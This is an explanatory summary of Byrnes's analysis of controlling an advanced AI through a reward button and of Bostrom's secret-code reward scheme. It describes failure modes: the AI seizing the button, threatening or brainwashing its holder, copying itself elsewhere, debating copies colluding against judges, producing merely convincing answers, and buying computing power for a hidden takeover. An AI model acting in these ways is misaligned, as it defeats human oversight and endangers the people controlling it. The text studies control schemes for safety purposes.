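Byrnes imagines a future AI that learns somewhat as a brain does, predicting which situations lead to reward and planning to bring them about. Its developers would first let it gain a good understanding of the world. They would then switch off competing drives, such as curiosity, and press the button a few times while the AI watched. Since each press comes just before the reward, the AI should come to want presses, much as a person who has tried an addictive drug wants more. Byrnes thinks a few presses would be enough.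 A commenter doubts that the AI would simply want more presses, because addicts often want to be rid of their craving or to find a better drug. Byrnes answers that people want to quit because of their other drives, which the developers would have switched off.

In his example, the developers give the AI $100,000 and promise to press the button if they can later withdraw $1 billion. After withdrawing the money, they wait a year while lawyers and accountants look for crimes and other tricks. The developers need only keep their promises and be able to tell whether the result is acceptable, even if they don't understand the AI's business strategy.

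The arrangement works only as long as the AI gets more button presses by working than by any other means. It fails once the AI can steal the button, brainwash or threaten the person who holds it, or send a copy of itself elsewhere to gather the power to do these things later. Byrnes admits that an AI able to earn $1 billion by itself could probably do some of these things already. The reward is also more than a year away, so the offer works only on a far-sighted AI, and the same concern with the distant future makes a takeover attractive.

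### Buying time with the button

Byrnes considers using the arrangement temporarily to have the AI work out a safer way to build AI, pressing the button if the answer is good. But the AI only needs to produce a convincing answer, and researchers already disagree about which plans would work. The developers could have two copies of the AI argue over each plan, but both would gain from controlling the buttons, so they have a reason to cooperate against the judges. Byrnes expects the AI would find it easier to escape than to solve the problem.

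He also quotes a proposal from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that makes the reward harder to steal. The developers generate secret codes before they build the AI, make it value receiving them, and destroy the codes if it tries to seize them. The first code gives it 99% of all the value it could ever get, the second gives 99% of what remains, and so on. If the AI has a 99% chance of getting each code by cooperating, its expected value is 0.99 of the total. It should cooperate if rebelling would reduce its chance of getting the next code to 98%, because its expected value would then be at most (0.98 × 0.99) + 0.01 = 0.9802, even if the rebellion secured every later code.

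Bostrom recognised that the AI might not trust the developers to hand over the codes, or might think they would fail to notice good work. If it thought these risks were greater than the risk of rebelling, it would rebel. Byrnes adds that nobody knows how to give an AI an exact goal of this kind. He thinks training could produce something similar, but that it would be only slightly safer than a button on a wall.

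Developers give up less capability with a reward button than with the other methods, since the AI can plan without a limit on how far ahead it looks and use strategies that nobody understands. For the same reason, the button doesn't reduce the AI's interest in computing power. An AI told to turn $100,000 into $1 billion has a legitimate reason to buy processors, and the developers would struggle to tell whether it was also buying them to help it seize the button.
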